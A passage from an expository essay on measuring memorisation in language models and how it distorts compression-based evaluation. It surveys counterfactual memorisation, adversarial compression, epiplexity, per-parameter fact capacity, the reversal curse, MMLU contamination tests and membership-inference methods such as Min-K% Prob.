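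Because the formula replaces negative results with zero, noise alone can also produce a positive measure of memorisation. Suppose two equally good models, neither trained on the test text, differ by 20 bits on every passage, and each is ahead half the time. The measured memorisation is 20 bits for half the passages and zero for the rest, an average of 10 bits, although the true value is zero. Running the same calculation on new text would show how large this error is, as Tan and colleagues' check did for random strings.

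Hubble's standard models are nearly ideal references for the models trained with the inserted passages. The difference in code length between the two models on an inserted passage would be a good estimate of what the insertion added.

### An artificial language with known rules

An invented language removes the need for a reference model, because its designers know the true probabilities. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, published in September 2026, Wang Bojun, Holly Jenkins and Elizabeth Wonnacott used a language of 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sequence has one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, and one from category U at the beginning or end. Someone who knows the rules but not the training data needs 1 bit to encode the position of the U token and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to encode each of the six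 tokens. The total is 20.93 bits for every grammatical sequence.

If a trained model codes a familiar sequence in 15 bits, it must therefore store 5.93 bits of detail about that sequence. It could not code all one million training sequences this briefly. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so their average code length cannot fall below log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.93 bits. Half of all grammatical sequences are in the training set, so knowing exactly which ones saves an average of only 1 bit per training sequence.

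Wang Bojun and colleagues trained three small Transformers for a million steps and tracked the code lengths of familiar sequences and of unseen ones, which contained combinations of A to E tokens kept out of training. In all three models, both code lengths first fell together towards 20.93 bits. In the smallest model, they stayed close to it. In the middle-sized model, the code length later dropped below 20.93 bits for familiar sequences and rose above it for unseen ones. The gap was widest in the largest model, which became much worse at coding unseen sequences as it memorised familiar ones.

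Wang Bojun and colleagues conclude that generalisation begins at the start of training, whereas Morris and colleagues say that models memorise until they are full and only then begin to generalise. The experiments conflict less directly than the conclusions, because Morris and colleagues compared models after long training on datasets of different sizes, while Wang Bojun and colleagues followed each model throughout training on one dataset. A model could learn general patterns early and later lose them as it memorised a small dataset, and someone who looked only at the end of training would miss the earlier learning.

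A fixed capacity also fits the artificial-language results. There are 100,000 combinations of A to E tokens, and recording whether each one was in the training data takes about 100,000 bits. The layer sizes imply roughly 1,900, 30,000 and 208,000 parameters for the three models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold about 7,000, 110,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest model has far too little room for the list, the middle one has barely enough, and the largest has plenty, which matches the order in which memorisation appeared.

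The true probabilities of English are unknown, so Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, estimate the entropy of each token in real text. They use a network that receives the preceding tokens and a compressed summary of the whole passage, and they count the bits in the summary. They prove that pushing a model's loss below the entropy of its training data makes the model generalise less well. In their experiments, models trained towards the estimated entropies but not below them generalised better than models trained in the usual way.

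Estimates like these might provide a baseline for English, but the estimating network also has to learn from text. If it had memorised the test passage, its estimate would be too low. Entropy is also an average, and real sentences vary widely in predictability. A sentence that takes fewer bits than average to encode may be a cliché rather than memorised text. The artificial language avoids this problem because every sequence in it has the same baseline.

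### Training without the document

For real text, the most direct way to get a clean reference is to train models without the document in question. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define a document's counterfactual memorisation as the average performance on it of models that trained on it, minus the average performance of models that did not. Training a pair of models for each document would take a lot of compute, and random differences between training runs would obscure the effect of a single document. They instead trained 400 models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had seen any particular document and 300 had not. The same 400 models could be used for every document.

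Zhang and colleagues measured performance as the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was correct. On English Wikipedia, the models got 66% of tokens right in their training articles and 50% in unseen ones. These small models went through their data 60 times, so the gap doesn't show how large Chinchilla's would be. The same design would work with code length, which would give a result in bits.

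The documents with the highest scores tended to be in capital letters, in several languages or laid out as tables. Articles written from a template, such as Wikipedia's entries on unincorporated communities in Virginia, scored low. Among news articles with at least one near-duplicate, those with more duplicates had lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). When Zhang and colleagues left out one copy of an article, others often remained in the training data, so the models meant to be trained without that article had still been trained on nearly identical text. The correlation therefore need not conflict with the Hubble result, in which more copies of a passage led to more memorisation.

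A widely copied Wikipedia article could therefore have near-zero counterfactual memorisation even if the model could recite it. To measure how overlap affects a compression test, researchers would have to leave all the copies out of the training data together.

The same 400 models can also show how training on one document affects predictions of another. Two websites published almost identical versions of an Associated Press story about the former pope, Benedict XVI. Training on one version raised accuracy on the other by 12 percentage points, compared with 17 points on the version itself. For two differently worded reports of a turkey recall, training on one raised accuracy on the other by about 4 points, compared with about 21 points on the report itself, so sharing facts helped much less than sharing wording.

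Models trained without the document can be a misleading baseline if they train for too long. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that such a model first gets better at predicting an unseen string, as it learns the language, and then gets worse, as it memorises other strings. Their alternative, contextual memorisation, uses as its baseline the lowest loss that a model trained without the string ever reaches on it.

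Suppose an overtrained model codes familiar sequences of the artificial language in 20 bits and unseen ones in 30. Counterfactual memorisation would be about 10 bits per sequence. But the familiar sequences are only 0.93 bits below the 20.93-bit baseline, and the rest of the gap comes from damage to the model's general knowledge. Contextual memorisation would be close to 0.93 bits if the unseen sequences had reached the baseline earlier in training.

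The choice of measure can reverse the order in which strings appear to become memorised. Ghosh and colleagues trained the language model Mistral-7B on an artificial language and tracked three strings that occurred at different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most frequent string was memorised first. That string was memorised last according to the counterfactual and contextual measures, because the model could learn most of what it needed to predict it from similar strings.

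Retraining the largest models to measure memorisation is impractical. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only the trained model and a sample of its training data. The measure divides the probability the model assigns to a passage's ending after the passage's own beginning by the average probability it assigns to the same ending after beginnings chosen at random from the training data. A stock phrase is fairly probable after many beginnings, so its ratio is low. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label as memorised were also probable after many beginnings.

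On 50 passages in a small model, the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71. A high ratio can still come from generalisation. For example, the digits of 2^100 are extremely improbable after a random beginning, but a model that can do arithmetic would give them a high probability after a question that asks for them.

### Looking for the shortest prompt

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) use a different kind of compression. They search for the shortest prompt, even if it is gibberish, that makes a model output a given text exactly. The model always chooses the most probable next token. The adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in the text divided by the number in the prompt. They count a training text as memorised if its ratio is above 1.

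A program has to search for the prompt by trial and error. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them to make the target text more probable. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models. They never found a prompt shorter than the target for random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations and for some sentences from Wikipedia. Those Wikipedia sentences, such as a stock description of a historic apartment building in Indianapolis, appear many times on the web.

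This method can detect memorised text even when a model has learned to withhold it. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model on invented author profiles and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of forgetting, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. Like other tests based on output, the method can mistake generated text for memorised text. For example, a short request to count from 1 to 1,000 produces a long text that the model need not have memorised.

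The adversarial compression ratio is much less suitable for correcting a compression score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, specifying each prompt token takes 15.6 bits, so a five-token prompt takes 78 bits. If that prompt produces a 20-token sentence, the ratio is 4. At the 3.2 bits per token of the earlier example, arithmetic coding would need only 64 bits for an unseen sentence of the same length. The prompt search therefore finds strongly memorised text but misses the partial memorisation that can make a code a few bits shorter.

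### Separating structure from randomness

The measures so far apply to particular texts. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a learner with limited computing time can find in a whole dataset X. They take the two-part code and add a time limit. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data within time T, they choose the one with the smallest total

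|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data. The average code length of the data under that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to anyone with the same computing time. Random strings have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can give them all equal probability and a longer one wouldn't save anything. By this definition, the millions of bits that Morris and colleagues' models stored about random strings are not structure.

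Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is the number of extra bits the network used while it was still learning. In the earlier prequential code example, this area is the 200,000 bits used beyond 800 per passage.

The final loss must be measured on text that the network has not trained on. If the pure memoriser's final loss were measured on its own training text, it would be close to zero, and nearly all of the 8 million bits in its code would count as structure. Finzi and colleagues note that overfitting could distort the simple estimate, and they give a more rigorous method in which one network learns from samples generated by another. This method takes two to ten times as long and its estimates are usually several times smaller,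 but both methods rank datasets in much the same way.

Their experiments show that networks can learn more that is useful from data they compress less well. They trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The position-first format was harder to predict, so its code was longer, but it had higher epiplexity. Networks trained on it were later about as good at chess puzzles as those trained on the moves-first format, and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

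Epiplexity doesn't distinguish grammar from repeated text. If a dataset contains 100 copies of an encyclopedia article, the best program will store the article once, which saves most of the bits needed to encode the other 99 copies. The stored article then counts as structure. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task.

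### How far capacity limits a compression score

Morris and colleagues' capacity figure gives a rough limit on how much memorisation could lower the average compression rate over a model's training data. A model of Chinchilla's size has 70 billion parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could hold 252 billion bits. Spread evenly over 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives

252 billion bits / 1.4 trillion tokens = 0.18 bits per token

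A token of four bytes takes 32 bits uncompressed, so the saving would be about 0.6 percentage points of compression rate. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the same calculation gives 0.006 points. The calculation assumes that the model uses all its capacity for memorisation and none for general knowledge of language.

Morris and colleagues' results on membership inference, the task of telling whether a text was in the training data, are consistent with this. They fitted a formula to their small models, and its predictions for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters were mostly accurate to within a few points. The formula implies that if a model is trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, it is essentially impossible to tell from the loss on an average training text whether the text was in the training data.

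The capacity figure is a much longer extrapolation, because the largest models in the random-string experiments had about 20 million parameters and Chinchilla has 3,500 times as many. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the average saving would be about 0.1 percentage points. Each parameter occupies 16 bits, which sets a firmer limit of 0.8 bits per token, or 2.5 percentage points.

Even that limit applies only to an average over distinct text. Memorised amounts provably cannot add up to more than the model's information if the texts are independent, but copies of the same article are not. If a passage occurs ten times in the training data, one stored bit can shorten the encoding of all ten copies, so storing it can reduce the total training loss ten times as much. If the model divided its capacity equally among all occurrences, it would hold 1.8 bits per token about this passage, enough to lower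 its compression rate by 5.6 points. Famous Wikipedia articles may have far more than ten copies.

The limit on total storage barely constrains how much of enwik9 alone a model could have memorised. If Chinchilla's compression rate on unseen Wikipedia text were 10%, memorisation would have to save 17 MB, about 0.05% of the model's estimated capacity, to bring its enwik9 score down to 8.3%.

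## Memorised facts and what a model knows

Those 17 MB could consist of copied sentences, facts such as birth dates, or both. Morris and colleagues' measure counts either kind as unintended memorisation if the reference model lacks it. But nobody can deduce a stranger's birth date from general rules. A model that gives the right date must have stored it, so a test of knowledge has to reward storage. Reciting the exact sentence that contains the date takes far more storage and shows little more knowledge, because hundreds of other sentences could state the same fact.

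### Why accurate learning can require memorisation

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that a learner sometimes needs to memorise in order to generalise, although machine learning textbooks usually treat the two as opposites. The proof concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label to each input, such as the name of the object in a photograph. A classifier has memorised a training example's label if it gets the label right after training on the full dataset, but probably wouldn't if that example were left out. Counterfactual memorisation applies the same comparison to text.

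In real data, a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Suppose a classifier is trained on n bird photographs, only one of which shows an owl from below. If about one in n future photographs will be of that kind, the classifier should memorise this one. If such photographs will hardly ever recur, memorising it is almost useless. A single photograph isn't enough to determine which case applies.

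For example, suppose that for every useful kind with frequency 1/n there are 100 freak kinds with frequency 1/(100n). The useful kind appears exactly once in the training data with a probability of about 0.37, and on average about 0.99 of the 100 freak kinds appear exactly once. Roughly 27% of the examples seen once are therefore worth remembering, and the average future frequency of a kind seen once is 0.28/n. Each such kind that the classifier gets wrong adds 0.28/n, on average, to its expected error rate.

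Feldman's proof applies this reasoning to any distribution of frequencies. The expected error is a sum over all kinds of example. Each term is the probability that the classifier gets the kind wrong, multiplied by the kind's expected frequency given the training data. For a kind in the training data, the classifier can make the first factor zero by remembering the label. The second factor depends only on how many times the kind appeared, whatever the algorithm does. For kinds that never appeared, the best any algorithm can do is guess the most probable label. Any algorithm's error therefore exceeds the best possible error by at least

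τ₁ × m₁ + τ₂ × m₂ + …

where m₁ is the number of kinds seen once that it gets wrong, m₂ the number seen twice, and so on, and each τ is the expected frequency of a kind seen that many times.

Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best possible classifier has an error rate of about 15%, and a classifier that guessed on those single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

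The result depends on rare labels being impossible to work out from the other examples. This is true of birth dates but less obvious for other data. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, says it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that weren't. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random images.

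They also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, involving 2.9% of the test images, and most of those test images depended on a single training image. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing the training image in every pair reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all the loss was on the paired test images.

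Part of this benefit comes from overlap. Where the influence exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level, and most of those were separate photographs of similar things. Memorisation did help with new images, but by less than the totals, which include the overlap.

Feldman justifies memorisation by its effect on new examples. A stored birth date is useful whenever another document mentions it, but a stored sentence is useful only when someone repeats it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of memorised rare cases. A compression test on the training text can't distinguish useful from useless storage, because both shorten the code.

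### How few of the bits are facts

Facts also make up a small part of most text. In the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. One biography gives Anya Briar Forger's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. A program chose each fact at random from a list, such as 300 universities or 263 employers, except the place of work, which adds no bits because the employer determines it. Specifying one person's facts, including the pronoun, takes 47.6 bits.

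The biography is 333 bytes long, or 2,664 bits. Suppose a model that has never seen it compresses it to 10% of that size. We can compare two ways of improving on that model.

| Model | Bits for the facts | Bits for everything else | Total | Compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48 | 218 | 266 | 10% |
| Has stored all the facts | 0 | 218 | 218 | 8.2% |
| Predicts everything else 22% better | 48 | 170 | 218 | 8.2% |

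The last two models get the same score on this biography, which contains little except facts, but the last one could not answer a single question about Anya Forger. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that an institution's founding year holds about 9 bits of information if it lies between 1500 and 2025. Storing that year would improve the rate from 10% to 9.9% on the earlier 1,000-byte passage, which takes 800 bits to encode.

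Allen-Zhu and Li warn against using average loss to measure knowledge, because a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" takes bits to encode but contains no useful knowledge. Instead, they add up the loss on the names and facts alone.

### Two bits of fact per parameter

The amount a model has stored is the number of bits needed to specify the facts minus the model's loss on them, in bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored up to about 1 bit per parameter. These figures are lower than the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found with random text, but the two studies used different material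 and estimation methods.

The wording could vary across the 1,000 appearances. Capacity was almost unchanged when another language model rewrote each biography 40 times, so the models did not need 40 times the space to store 40 versions. Repeating a single fixed version gave slightly lower capacity, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to space wasted on sentence structure.

Irrelevant text did much more damage. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Adding a marker to the useful text, similar to putting wikipedia.org at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to 2, because the models learned by themselves to prioritise the marked text.

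At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, but their comparison relies on a rough guess about how much knowledge 20.5 billion words contain. Also, many facts in Wikipedia appear far fewer than 100 times on the whole web.

Later theory supports the idea that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that one block of a Transformer can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F. This is the best possible growth rate, since picking one of F answers for each fact takes log₂ F bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that the number of facts can grow exponentially with a Transformer's dimension, the length of the list of numbers representing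 each token. However, a fixed number of 16-bit parameters can't store exponentially many bits.

Bojie Li tested ordinary models with 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as when a little-known museum opened. Across 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Small models have steadily become better at reasoning, but newer models answered hardly any more of these questions correctly than older models of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had improved as fast as other abilities, accuracy would have risen by 1.3 points a month.

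One of Li's filters removed any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which probably strengthened the link with size. Even so, the results fit the claim that better training can't compress facts away, and they suggest one reason why a larger model would compress Wikipedia better without reasoning any better.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot retrieve

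In an earlier part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) gave each of 100,000 invented people one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. After training, the models predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Models trained on five versions of each biography, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, answered 96.6% correctly.

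To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to read the facts from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. With a single fixed version, they could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before its name appeared, when accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole string of facts before it rather than to the person. With five shuffled versions, they could identify the employer from the internal state at the person's name.

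Both models would compress the original biography very well, because a compression test supplies the preceding sentences. Counting only the bits for facts would not distinguish the two models. A fair code-length test of knowledge has to reword the fact, for example by measuring how many bits the model needs to encode the answer to a question.

Including questions about half of the people in the original training data, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. Rewriting some people's biographies also improved accuracy on people who had only one version. A model may therefore be able to answer questions about an obscure person with a single Wikipedia article, because it has learned how biographies work from the many descriptions of famous people.

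In another part of the series, on using stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models until they could output everyone's birth month perfectly. The models still could not classify the month as odd or even unless they first wrote it down. They also could not identify a person from a given set of facts unless the training data had also put the facts before the name.

### Reversed questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave this last failure its usual name in *The Reversal Curse*. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 different wordings. When the training sentences put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

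When training had put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one after reading the description. The stored fact therefore saved no bits when encoding the name. A compression test detects a fact only when the text presents it in a direction the model has learned.

The gap was smaller for real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. Letting models reason before answering narrowed the gap. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The paper concludes that models have the association in both directions but have more difficulty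 recalling it in reverse.

A model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the direction it learned. If the options for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son include Tom Cruise, the model can recall who Tom Cruise's mother is and match the answer, so a correct choice doesn't show that it stores the fact as a single two-way memory. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign of such a memory even with training methods that fix reversal failures by making models predict both ends of a fact. The networks seemed to store each direction as a separate entry. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on facts in both orders answered almost equally well in either direction.

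If a model correctly answers a question that asks for a fact in reverse, that is good evidence that it has stored more than one fixed sentence, though its training data may have stated the fact in both directions. A model that answers wrongly may still have stored the fact.

### Rewording and masked answer options

Rewording questions is an easier test to apply to existing benchmarks. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used it on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 questions from six subjects. One was a paraphrase, and the other was an indirect version that described the key people or things without naming them.

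Two masking tests used a separate set of 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In the first, the model was told which answer was correct and had to write one of the wrong answers, which was hidden. Knowing the subject should help little with the exact wording of a wrong answer. In the second, the longest suitable word was removed from the question and the model had to fill it in.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect | Hidden option restored exactly | Missing word restored exactly |
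|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 19.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 13.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21.4% | 57.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% | 14.2% | 47.4% |

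The first three columns show accuracy on the questions. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points from the original to the indirect version. Reddy and Karmakar's breakdown by subject implies a fall of 11.5 points, because it starts from an average of 66.0% on the original questions instead of 61.5%. They don't explain the discrepancy.

DeepSeek-R1's results look like the product of a technical fault. It scored 29.2%, but guessing among four options would score 25%, and a capable model should do much better. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that the model memorised the ideas in the questions without the wording. A simpler explanation is that they failed to extract its answers properly, which would also account for the two scores of exactly zero.

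Even without these problems, the drop would be hard to interpret. An indirect question adds a step, because the model has to work out who or what the description refers to. GPT-4o may also have made mistakes when rewriting the questions, or worded them in a way that suited it. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the paraphrases. A set of newly written questions, reworded in the same way, would show how much accuracy falls when the model can't have seen the originals. The breakdown by subject doesn't make the drop easier to interpret. A web search found the most matches for science, technology and mathematics questions (18.1%), yet accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.1 points, compared with 19.8 in law.

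Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as contaminated if a model restored the missing word, or at least half of the hidden option's words. By that standard, an average of 72.5% of the questions were contaminated. They assumed that a model with no prior exposure would restore the missing word about 0.002% of the time, as if it were picking a word at random from a whole vocabulary, but people often fill in missing words by understanding the sentence.

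Hutter uses the same kind of task to argue for the opposite conclusion in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's answers to contestants. He removes 12 words from a Wikipedia passage about web page markup. A reader can restore one of them, "two", by counting the types of reference listed later in the sentence, while others require knowledge of markup languages. He argues that a program that restores such words as well as a person does has the same understanding. Without results on unseen questions, a score of 47.4% could reflect either memory or understanding.

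Reproducing a hidden answer option is better evidence of memorisation, but only if the wording can't be worked out another way. MMLU's Moral Scenarios questions offer the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", so anyone who sees three of them can supply the fourth.

### Hutter's and Chollet's views of intelligence

Whether stored facts should count towards intelligence depends on how we define intelligence. Hutter informally defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, and includes knowledge among its aspects. He says that enwik9 contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult has. Predicting what happens next is central to achieving goals, and a stored fact is as legitimate a source of predictions as a rule of grammar. On this view, training a model on the test text is acceptable, provided that everything the model stores counts towards the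 compressed size, as the Hutter Prize requires.

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Skill alone proves little, because developers can produce it by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's formula averages the following ratio over many tasks:

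generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution to the test that is missing from the shortest program that solves the training examples. If the test was among the training examples, that program already solves it and the difficulty is zero. By this measure, a model that compresses a text from its training data provides no evidence of intelligence, however short the code is and even if its size is counted correctly.

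Chollet's measure would also change the ranking of models that had not read the test. Suppose two models, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 40 trillion, compress a new encyclopedia equally well. Chollet would consider the first model more intelligent, if both started with the same built-in knowledge.

Hutter's and Chollet's views are most similar for a prequential code that starts with an untrained network. The network in the earlier example took 1 million bits to encode 1,000 passages, which was 200,000 more than it would have taken at its final rate throughout. A second network that reached the same final rate with half as many extra bits would take 900,000. Hutter would prefer the second network because its code is shorter, and Chollet would prefer it because it learned more from the same experience.

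Hutter and Chollet still differ over memorised facts. An obituary may give a birth date that no earlier document mentioned. With 365 days and about 100 plausible years, even a perfect learner would need roughly 15 bits to encode the date. A model that had read the date elsewhere would save those bits, and Hutter would count that saving as knowledge. Chollet tries to keep such advantages out of the test. The puzzles in his benchmark, ARC, use coloured grids and assume only basic ideas that almost everyone shares, such as objects and counting.

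## Evidence from models whose training data are secret

Researchers need to know what was in a model's training data to tell whether the model worked something out or had already seen it, but developers seldom publish that information. Outsiders can still check whether a model predicts particular texts suspiciously well, and compare how well it compresses text from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting data.

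### Searching the training data

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test text, usually by breaking it into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Searching for short runs produces coincidental matches because many documents share stock phrases, but searching only for long runs misses edited copies. If someone changed every tenth word of an article, no unchanged run would be longer than nine words, and a search for 13-word matches would find nothing. Yet a copy altered this lightly has well over half the effect of an exact copy, according to Shilov and colleagues' figures.

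Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that were not in the training data of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They searched the published training data, 8.3 tebibytes of text, for passages of 40 words or more that also appeared in their candidate documents. They removed 156 candidates, although they had chosen all of them to be new. Paraphrases and shorter matches may remain.

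Whether overlap between training data and test data counts as contamination depends on the test. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, recount that GPT-3's developers found overlap with over 90% of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, regard such matches as false positives, since the training data may contain the passages without the questions. The same match would be a true positive in a compression test, which measures how well the model compresses the passage itself.

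If a model's training data are secret, searching the web is a poor substitute for searching the data. Reddy and Karmakar flagged an MMLU question as contaminated if more than 30% of its 8-word sequences, along with the correct answer, appeared in the top five search results. They flagged 13.8% of 513 questions. This shows that those questions are on the web now, but not that any model trained on them. Their estimate that contamination raised accuracy by 4 percentage points is even weaker, because they did not measure how much contamination helped. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and by a constant of 0.4.

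### Min-K% Prob and easy text

Other methods need only the model's probabilities. The best known is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which a model assigns very low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. The method therefore averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens (Shi and colleagues use k = 20). A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

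The following invented sentences have ten tokens each, so the score is the average for the two least likely tokens.

| Sentence | Bits for each token | Total bits | Min-20% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, never seen | 1, 2, 1, 7, 1, 3, 1, 6, 2, 1 | 25 | −6.5 |
| The same sentence after memorisation | 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 13 | −2.5 |
| Plain, never seen | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 13 | −2.0 |

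A threshold of −3 would correctly separate the first two rows. It would also flag the plain sentence, which the model has never seen but which scores higher than the memorised one. Total code length can't distinguish these two sentences either, since both take 13 bits. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this weakness in practice, where Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text as training data if it consists of common words.

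Shi and colleagues tested their method, Min-K% Prob, on WikiMIA, which contains 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards and 394 older pages that the models had probably trained on. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. But the two groups of pages differ in date and subject. Banaei and colleagues report that, on several published test sets of this kind, classifiers that did not use the language model at all beat the best reported detection methods.

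A similar problem affects Shi and colleagues' finding about copyrighted books. They concluded that for nearly 90 of 100 books from a collection called Books3, more than half of the excerpts tested had been in GPT-3's training data. They set the threshold for classifying an excerpt as training data by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with 50 first published in 2023. The threshold may therefore partly separate well-known older books from new ones.

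Results are weaker in other tests. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.56 to 0.62 for Min-K% Prob on five open models, depending on text length. When Banaei and colleagues compared training documents with unseen ones of the same kind, length and difficulty, Min-K% Prob scored 0.527 and the average log-probability 0.519. These methods mostly measure how predictable a text is.

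### Why membership inference fails on typical text

Stronger membership inference methods account for how hard a text is to predict by comparing the model with reference models that did not train on that text, much as Morris and colleagues do when they measure unintended memorisation.

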